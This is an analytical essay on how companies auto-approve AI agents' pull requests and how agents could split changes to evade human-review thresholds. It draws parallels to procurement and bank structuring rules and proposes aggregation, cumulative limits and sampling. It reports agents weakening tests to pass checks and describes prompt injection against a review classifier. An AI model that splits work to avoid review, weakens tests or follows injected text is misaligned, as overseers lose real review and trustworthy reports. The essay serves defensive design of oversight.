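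The reclassification might be justified, since some files in an authentication folder are harmless. But the guide's examples of low-risk work include adding new login providers, which can change who has access to the system. Ona would send such a change to a person. The guide calls for data on which files are safe to reclassify, but that data would be just as good a reason to reclassify them without a target.

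Growth in the number of changes adds to the pressure. If a company has 1,000 pull requests a week and approves 60% automatically, people review 400. If agents triple the total to 3,000, people have to review 1,200, more than they did before the company automated any approvals. To get back to 400, the company would have to approve about 87% automatically. A manager could feel obliged to raise the target even if the new changes were no safer than the old ones.

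Anthropic's Claude Code team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who may be the author, without any increase in reverts or incidents, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術* (2026), a Japanese summary of a company post. The team tracks approvals, comments and waiting time, and counts the time people spend repairing faults as well as reviewing. If reverts and incidents rise, it concludes that it has only moved the work elsewhere.

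That is a better target because it accounts for the consequences of being wrong. The team also has a second classifier that can request another person even when the risk tier requires nobody, and in incident reviews it asks which check should have caught the fault. But the number of faults can grow even if the rate doesn't. The company's main codebase went from about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. With that growth, a constant revert rate would mean about 12 times as many reverts a day.

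VirtusLab also recommends watching faults after the merge, but the evidence it asks for includes logs showing no reverts among Green changes. A team close to its target would have a reason to patch a faulty change instead of reverting it, even when reverting is safer.

Its monthly accuracy check also misses most Green changes, because it compares the classifier's labels with the results of human review, which Green changes normally don't get. To cover them, the company would have to send a random sample to reviewers who don't know the label. If 1% of Green changes were misclassified, a sample of 50 would include at least one misclassified change about 40% of the time, and a sample of 300 about 95% of the time.

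## Whether agents can get round classification by splitting changes

Most of the rules described so far apply to each change separately, but whoever writes the change, whether an agent or a person, decides what to include in it. Work that would need a person's approval as one change can therefore go through as several changes that don't. Reviewers who check a random sample of approved changes could miss this, because each change in the sample may belong in its class.

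### The arithmetic of splitting

Ona sends any pull request of 1,000 lines or more to a person. A 4,500-line change would therefore get a reviewer, but if its author split it into five changes of 900 lines, none of them would. The same is true of limits on any other quantity that shrinks when work is split, such as the number of files or customers affected. A lower limit only increases the number of parts needed, which would be 23 for this change if the limit were 200 lines.

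Rules based on the kind of change are harder to get round by splitting. If every edit to the login code needs human review, dividing the work doesn't avoid the rule, because at least one part still edits that code. Ona's other five criteria are of this kind. However, the reviewer who gets that part may not see the others, and the edit may look harmless without them.

Limits on risk have the same weakness as limits on size. Suppose software approves any change with less than a 1% chance of failure, and an agent submits a piece of work in ten parts that each have a 0.4% chance. If the parts fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is:

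```
1 − (1 − 0.004)¹⁰ ≈ 0.039
```

Each of the ten parts has a 0.4% chance of failing, which is well under the limit. But if the parts fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is about 3.9%, almost four times the limit. If the agent made the same wrong assumption in every part, that chance could be as low as 0.4%, but all ten parts would then fail together. The chance of at least one failure can't be higher than 4% (10 × 0.4%), so 3.9% is close to the worst case.

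The change would have been just as likely to fail if the agent hadn't split it, but a person would have looked at it first.

These figures leave out faults that arise only when parts combine. Suppose an agent is adding delivery charges to an online shop. In one change, it starts storing parcel weights in grams and updates all the code that uses them. In another, written against the older code, it calculates the charge from a weight in kilograms. Each change works by itself, but with both in place the shop would charge for a two-kilogram parcel as if it weighed two tonnes.

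Ten parts form 45 pairs. If each pair had a 0.1% chance of clashing like this, the chance of at least one clash would be about 4.4% (1 − 0.999⁴⁵), which is more than the risk from the parts' own faults. A reviewer who looks at each part separately checks none of those pairs.

### Why agents should often split their work anyway

A company can't forbid splitting outright, because small changes are easier to review and undo. Reverting a faulty 4,500-line change removes all 4,500 lines, including the good ones. If the same work is split into five changes, engineers can often revert only the faulty one, provided the others don't depend on it.

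GitHub now teaches agents to split large changes. Its *Turn one giant AI-generated pull request to a reviewable stack* uses the example of adding product search to a shopping assistant. As a single pull request, the work changes 1,721 lines, and the reviewer in the example puts off reviewing it. GitHub recommends a stack instead, a series of pull requests that each build on the one below. From bottom to top, the layers are the product data, the search service, the code that connects the assistant to the search, and the product cards that customers see.

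Reviewers read the stack from the top down to learn what the work is for, then review it from the bottom up. Someone who knows the data can review the bottom layer without studying the product cards. If an agent corrects the bottom layer after a review, GitHub blocks the merge until the layers above include the correction.

Automated checks run on every layer of a stack. Each layer contains the ones below it, so the checks on the top layer run on all the code together. They can therefore catch some faults that checks on separate changes would miss. If the agent had stacked the delivery charge on top of the change to grams, a test of the charge would have used the new weights.

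But the four layers average about 430 lines. The whole feature is over Ona's limit, yet each layer would be under it unless one was much larger than the rest. If a company taught its agents to make stacks so that people could review the changes properly, its approval software could stop requiring human review of those changes.

Rootly, which makes incident management software, tried stacks and gave them up. According to InfoQ's *Rootly Drops Small PR Rule as Agentic AI Changes Code Review Economics*, the company had limited pull requests to a few hundred lines for two years. The stacks its agents produced were technically correct, but comments on one pull request often depended on decisions in another, so reviewers had to work across several browser tabs.

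Rootly now accepts whole features and has an AI reviewer assess what users would notice if the change had a bug. Rootly believes that faults in agents' code usually come from missing context, such as when a change drops a database column that a background job still uses. This is one company's account, and InfoQ gives no fault figures from before or after the new policy. Dropping the size limit removes one reason to split work artificially, but it also gives the human reviewer more to review. Whether to split a change probably depends on whether each layer makes sense on its own, as the product data in GitHub's example does and half of a refund calculation might not.

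### Good practice, habit and evasion

An agent that splits its work may be following good practice, either because the parts make sense separately or because someone asked it to. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* advises reviewers to request smaller pull requests when the edits touch more than five unrelated files, or when nobody can describe the purpose in one sentence.

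Splitting can also become a habit because small changes pass faster. Stark reports that Ona's engineers gradually moved to smaller changes because large, unfocused ones are more likely to fail the criteria and wait for a person. He calls this "a win for everyone", since smaller pull requests are easier for both people and the agent to review.

He is probably right about the agent. But at Ona, a pull request that meets the criteria no longer needs a human reviewer, so making pull requests easier for people to read helps little. If an engineer splits a 1,500-line change into two of 750 lines, code that a reviewer would have read in full may now get no review. A person still merges both changes, but may not read them.

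Splitting pull requests also makes Ona's productivity figures harder to interpret. The company merged 3.15 times as many pull requests after the change, but if their average size halved, it merged only about 1.6 times as much code. Ona could check this by charting pull request sizes before and after. A new cluster just below 1,000 lines would suggest that the limit was affecting the size of pull requests.

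Ona's comparison covers only pull requests written by people, so the same effect in agents is a plausible guess. Someone might write "keep pull requests small because they merge faster" in an agent's instructions, or a developer might train a model on data about which pull requests merged quickly. The agent would then split more of its work without trying to hide it from people.

Deliberate evasion means splitting a change to avoid an approval, whether the intent is the agent's or that of the person instructing it. Ona, Vercel and GitHub have all written in detail about agents and code review, but none of them documents a case of an agent doing this. For now, the risk is inferred from the arithmetic of splitting changes. The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that it never happens, because a log that treats every change separately wouldn't reveal it.

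The closest behaviour they describe is weakening tests. GitHub warns that some agents that fail automated checks weaken the tests until the checks pass, though it doesn't estimate how often. It advises reviewers to look at changes to tests and build settings before reading any other code, and to block any weakening that has no explicit justification. This shows that an agent can meet a requirement in a way that defeats its purpose. Weakened tests are easier to catch than split changes because the weakening is visible in the edits, while each part of a split change can look normal.

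An agent could split a change into the same five pull requests out of good practice, habit or evasion, and the code would not show which. Legislators faced this problem long before software companies did, because people could already split purchases and bank deposits.

### How procurement law adds up purchases

The US government allows quicker procedures for smaller purchases. According to the General Services Administration, the ceiling for "simplified acquisition" has been $350,000 since October 2025. An even lighter process covers "micro-purchases" of up to $15,000. Both resemble an approval class, since purchases below the ceiling get less scrutiny.

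The U.S. Code's *Simplified acquisition procedures* forbids officials from splitting a purchase above the simplified acquisition threshold into smaller ones to use the quicker procedures. *Part 13* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the detailed rulebook, extends the ban to the micro-purchase threshold. The government is rewriting that rulebook, and the new Part 13, in *FAR Overhaul*, still bans splitting purchases in order to use simplified procedures. Its rules for commercial purchases apply a similar ban to every threshold in the relevant subpart.

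The limit applies to the whole requirement, so officials have to add up everything they need, even if they buy it in several orders. Suppose an office needs ten printers at $4,000 each. Three orders of three printers and one order of a single printer would each be under $15,000, but the requirement is $40,000, so the office can't treat them as four micro-purchases. If the office needed only three printers in March, and a burst pipe ruined seven others in June, the June purchase would be a new requirement.

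Under government purchase card rules, several purchases of similar items count as a split if the buyer knew the total requirement at the first purchase and it was over the limit, even when the purchases are spread over time. Colleagues with the same supervisor also can't avoid the limit by each buying a share on their own card.

Intent also matters, because the regulation bans dividing a requirement "merely to" use a lighter procedure. An official with a real reason for separate purchases would presumably have a defence. But an auditor can decide most cases from what the office needed and when it knew it, without guessing the official's motive.

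### How banking law adds up deposits

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. eCFR's *Aggregation* requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or on behalf of the same person and add up to more than $10,000 paid in, or more than $10,000 taken out, in one business day. The bank must combine transactions from all its domestic branches, and a weekend deposit counts toward the next business day.

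If a shopkeeper deposits $4,000 at each of three branches on a Tuesday, the bank has to report $12,000, whatever the shopkeeper's reason for using three branches. If they deposit $6,000 on Tuesday and $6,000 on Wednesday, this rule doesn't add the deposits together.

A separate law in the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, makes it a crime to split or otherwise arrange transactions "for the purpose of evading" the reports, whether at one bank or several. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. The two deposits of $6,000 would be a crime if the shopkeeper separated them to avoid a report, but not if they were the takings from two busy days.

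Banks also have to report activity they suspect is illegal, and many had been reporting deposits just because they were close to the $10,000 limit. Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains that regulators clarified in October 2025 that this isn't enough. The bank must know, suspect, or have reason to suspect that the activity is unlawful. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance* reports that a senior Treasury official called it inefficient and unnecessary to spend time and money reporting such data about legitimate businesses.

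Lowering the threshold doesn't end splitting. In September 2026, the Treasury renewed an order that makes cheque cashers and similar businesses in some areas near the Mexican border report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* notes that the Treasury also encourages them to report transactions that seem designed to stay under $1,000. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury is considering higher thresholds elsewhere and may take account of how long a bank has known a customer.

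### What carries over to agents

The most useful idea in banking law is to keep totalling deposits separate from judging intent. A bank can use software to total a day's deposits without deciding whether anyone is a criminal. Approval software could total an agent's changes in the same way and send the work to a person when the total reached the limit, whether the agent had split the work out of good practice, out of habit or to avoid review.

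Intent would still matter for people, because the company can discipline them, while threatening an agent with punishment would achieve nothing. For example, an engineer who told an agent to keep every change under 1,000 lines so that nobody would read them has broken the company's rules.

The procurement rule suggests adding up all the changes an agent makes for one task, because the task is the natural equivalent of a requirement. A company often has better evidence of the task than an auditor has of an office's needs, because the request is in a ticket or a prompt. Rootly has even better evidence because it requires the person who prompted the agent to describe the reason for each change and its scope, and tells its AI assistants not to write those sections. A reviewer can compare that description with what the agent has submitted so far.

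The banking rule also covers transactions "on behalf of" a person, and agents need a similar rule. In GitHub's example, three agents write the four layers. If each agent had its own allowance of 1,000 lines, together they could change almost 3,000 lines on one task without a reviewer.

The guidance on deposits near the limit also applies to code changes. A change may be 900 lines long because the feature needed that much code. If a company treated every such change as suspicious, reviewers would waste time on honest work, much as the banks did.

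Changes are harder to add up than money. Three deposits of $4,000 always make $12,000, but the danger in ten changes depends on what they do and how they interact. A total can show that somebody should look at the whole piece of work, but can't measure its danger.

### Taking the label away from the author

The simplest remedy is to stop authors from classifying their own changes, as Ona does. This adds little work because software has to read the change anyway, but the company loses what the author knows unless authors can still ask for a review.

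Having independent software classify changes prevents an agent from labelling a risky change as safe, but it does very little to prevent splitting, because the agent still decides what goes into each change. If an agent splits a 4,500-line change into five 900-line changes, the software will correctly find that each is under the size limit.

### Classifying the whole task or session

A stronger remedy is to classify everything an agent does on a task as one change. Qodo, which sells AI code review, has moved towards this. Its *AI code review built for real issues, not noise* notes that one agent task can open a dozen pull requests in several repositories (separately stored codebases). Qodo's software groups them into a "work package", ranks the package by its impact on the codebase, its deadline risk and the problems found so far, and tells each reviewer what to do next.

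Grouping changes shows how large the work is, but not whether the changes conflict with each other. According to Qodo's *Multi-repo code review*, bundling pull requests from different repositories confirms that they are ready to merge together, but doesn't check whether a change in one repository breaks something in another.

Qodo offers a review that finds connected repositories and traces the effects of a change in both directions. According to its documentation, a reviewer limited to one repository can pass a change because it can't see the others. The software finds the connections automatically, or the team specifies them. If it misses a connection, such as a quarterly report reading directly from a database, it can't trace the change's effect on that report.

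The extra computing should be affordable. Vercel pays about 5.4 cents per assessment. Even if assessing a whole task cost ten times as much, it would be far cheaper than a few minutes of an engineer's time.

The larger drawback is the added delay and reading. One risky part would raise the class of the whole task, and ten harmless parts might have to wait with it for a reviewer. A company can limit this by using the whole task's class only to decide whether a person must review it. The reviewer could then read the work part by part, starting with the risky parts, so the company would keep the benefits of small changes.

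Timing is harder to handle, because an agent may merge the first part before it has written the last, when nobody knows yet that the task will reach 4,500 lines. The software would have to recalculate the total whenever a new part arrived. When a part took the total over the limit, the reviewer should see the earlier parts too, even though they are already live. The review would be too late to keep a fault in those parts from going live, but it can still stop the agent from building on it.

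People can also start two tasks that are really one, often for good reasons. An engineer might ask for the new weights on Monday and the delivery charge on Thursday, in separate sessions, without thinking of them as connected. Software that totals the changes in each session would count these as two small pieces of work.

For direct commands, OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an arrangement between the two approaches. When Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, tries to take an action that crosses a set boundary, a second agent decides whether the action should run. The second agent judges one action at a time but sees a compact transcript of the session, so it could notice that a command is dangerous because of what came before. However, the transcript leaves out some details, which may include those needed to recognise the danger.

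### Cumulative limits

A cumulative limit adds up changes over a period, whichever task they came from. Meta's daily caps on runbooks are a simple version, but they count diffs, so a one-line diff uses as much of the cap as a long one. A team could total the lines instead:

```
send to a person if
    lines in this change
  + agent-made lines in this service from the past 7 days
    that no person has reviewed
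  = 1,000 or more
```

If an agent submitted the five 900-line changes in one week, the software would approve the first. The second would bring the total to 1,800 lines, so it would go to a person. Its lines would stop counting after review, but the first change's 900 lines would still count, so each of the other three would also go to a person. People would read 3,600 of the 4,500 lines, and they could check the first change in the history.

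This protection would create more review work in busy services. If agents made 60 unrelated fixes of 40 lines each in one service every week, the first 24 would use 960 lines of the allowance, and people would have to review the other 36. A team might be tempted to raise the limit until it hardly stopped anything. It could instead exempt wording changes and others that can't affect how the software behaves, but only if a fixed rule can recognise them.

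Adding up risk would be fairer than adding up lines. If each fix had a 0.1% chance of failure, 20 of them would have about a 2% chance of at least one failure, and the team could set its limit at that level. But few companies have risk estimates good enough to add. Meta's percentiles only rank diffs against each other, so ten diffs at the 30th percentile don't have a meaningful total. HIGH and LOW labels can't be added either.

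A total for each service also misses work spread across several services. One task might change 900 lines in each of five services and stay under the limit in all of them, so the company needs a second total for the task or the person who requested it. Both totals depend on knowing who did the work. GitHub warns that if somebody updates a stack with the button on its website, the record names that person as the committer of the resulting edits. A total based on committers would then attribute the agent's lines to that person and leave them out of the count. Attaching an identifier to the task and keeping it on every change would be safer.

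The limit also applies only to a fixed period. Banks add up transactions over one business day, and the team in this example adds up changes over seven. An agent that builds a feature slowly over two months could stay under the limit throughout, even though nobody meant to avoid it. A longer period would catch more of these features but also count more unrelated work toward the limit.

### Checking dormant code when somebody switches it on

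Developers often merge a new feature while it is switched off, then turn it on later with a setting called a feature flag. Vercel's classifier treats switched-off features as low-risk, which is sensible while the feature stays off, because code that doesn't run can't harm customers. An agent could therefore build a payment feature in ten parts, each classified as low-risk, and all ten would run together for the first time when somebody turns the feature on.

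Turning on a flag should count as a separate change, and the software should classify it by all the code it activates, because the risk is in that code. Turning it on may take only a one-word edit on a settings page, with no pull request, so a classifier that reads only pull requests would never assess it.

Rootly has moved most of its checking to this point. It turns on a feature for its own team first, then for a few customers, then for 10% of customers, and finally for everyone. Every pull request must also explain how to undo the change safely, including any repairs to data. A staged release limits the harm only from faults that people notice quickly.

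The fresh check takes time just when the team wants to launch, and the reviewer may have to read code that an agent wrote months earlier. The check also can't cover every combination of flags, since ten on/off flags have 1,024 combinations. Some edits for a switched-off feature, such as changes to shared code, may take effect as soon as they merge, so the classifier has to confirm that the flag covers every edit.

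### Random human inspection

A company can also have a person read a random sample of automatically approved changes. Splitting a change makes it more likely that someone will read at least one part. If people read 5% of changes, that chance is 5% for a single change, about 23% for one split into five parts (1 − 0.95⁵), and about 40% for one split into ten.

One part may look fine on its own, so if it is selected for inspection, the rest of the task should be included. The inspector would then read all five 900-line changes in order, as a reviewer would have read the original. This is the only remedy here that doesn't depend on software recognising risk in advance. It can also show how often splitting happens and whether split changes contain more faults than others, which nobody seems to have measured.

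In a codebase where 230 pull requests skip review each week, a 5% sample would be about 12, plus the other pull requests from the same tasks. If the average task had four parts, people might read nearly 50 pull requests a week, which would use up much of the time that auto-approval saved. Instead of a flat 5%, a company could inspect 1% of documentation changes and 10% of changes to important services.

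Even so, a 5% sample would miss every part of about 77% of five-part tasks. Inspection also usually happens after the change is live, so it works better for checking whether a class is sound than for stopping a particular fault, and it is a poor safeguard against irreversible deletions.

### When text in a change misleads the classifier

A language-model classifier has another weakness. It reads text supplied by the change's author, which could contain instructions that the model wrongly follows. Vercel assumes that such instructions will sometimes work and tries to limit the damage.

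Vercel's classifier has no tools, so it can't run code, open files or contact other services. It can return only HIGH or LOW, and the surrounding software then either posts a warning comment or approves the change. Misleading text can cause a wrong rating, but it can't make the model do anything else. Changes from first-time contributors and placeholder accounts are assessed but never approved automatically. Vercel also removes invisible characters that could carry hidden instructions, and strips images and insecure links from the model's comments before posting them.

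Vercel doesn't claim that these defences are complete. It cites research by Carlini and colleagues in which attackers got past 12 published defences between 71% and 100% of the time. Vercel describes the worst case as one low-risk pull request being approved automatically. This understates the danger, because an attack would matter most if it got a high-risk pull request labelled LOW. Vercel's two fixed rules would still send some of those pull requests to a person, but others could reach customers without review, and a trick that worked once might work again before anyone noticed.

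The check on authors is also weaker when agents write the code. An agent working for a trusted engineer might copy misleading text from a stranger's bug report, and the pull request would still come from a trusted account.
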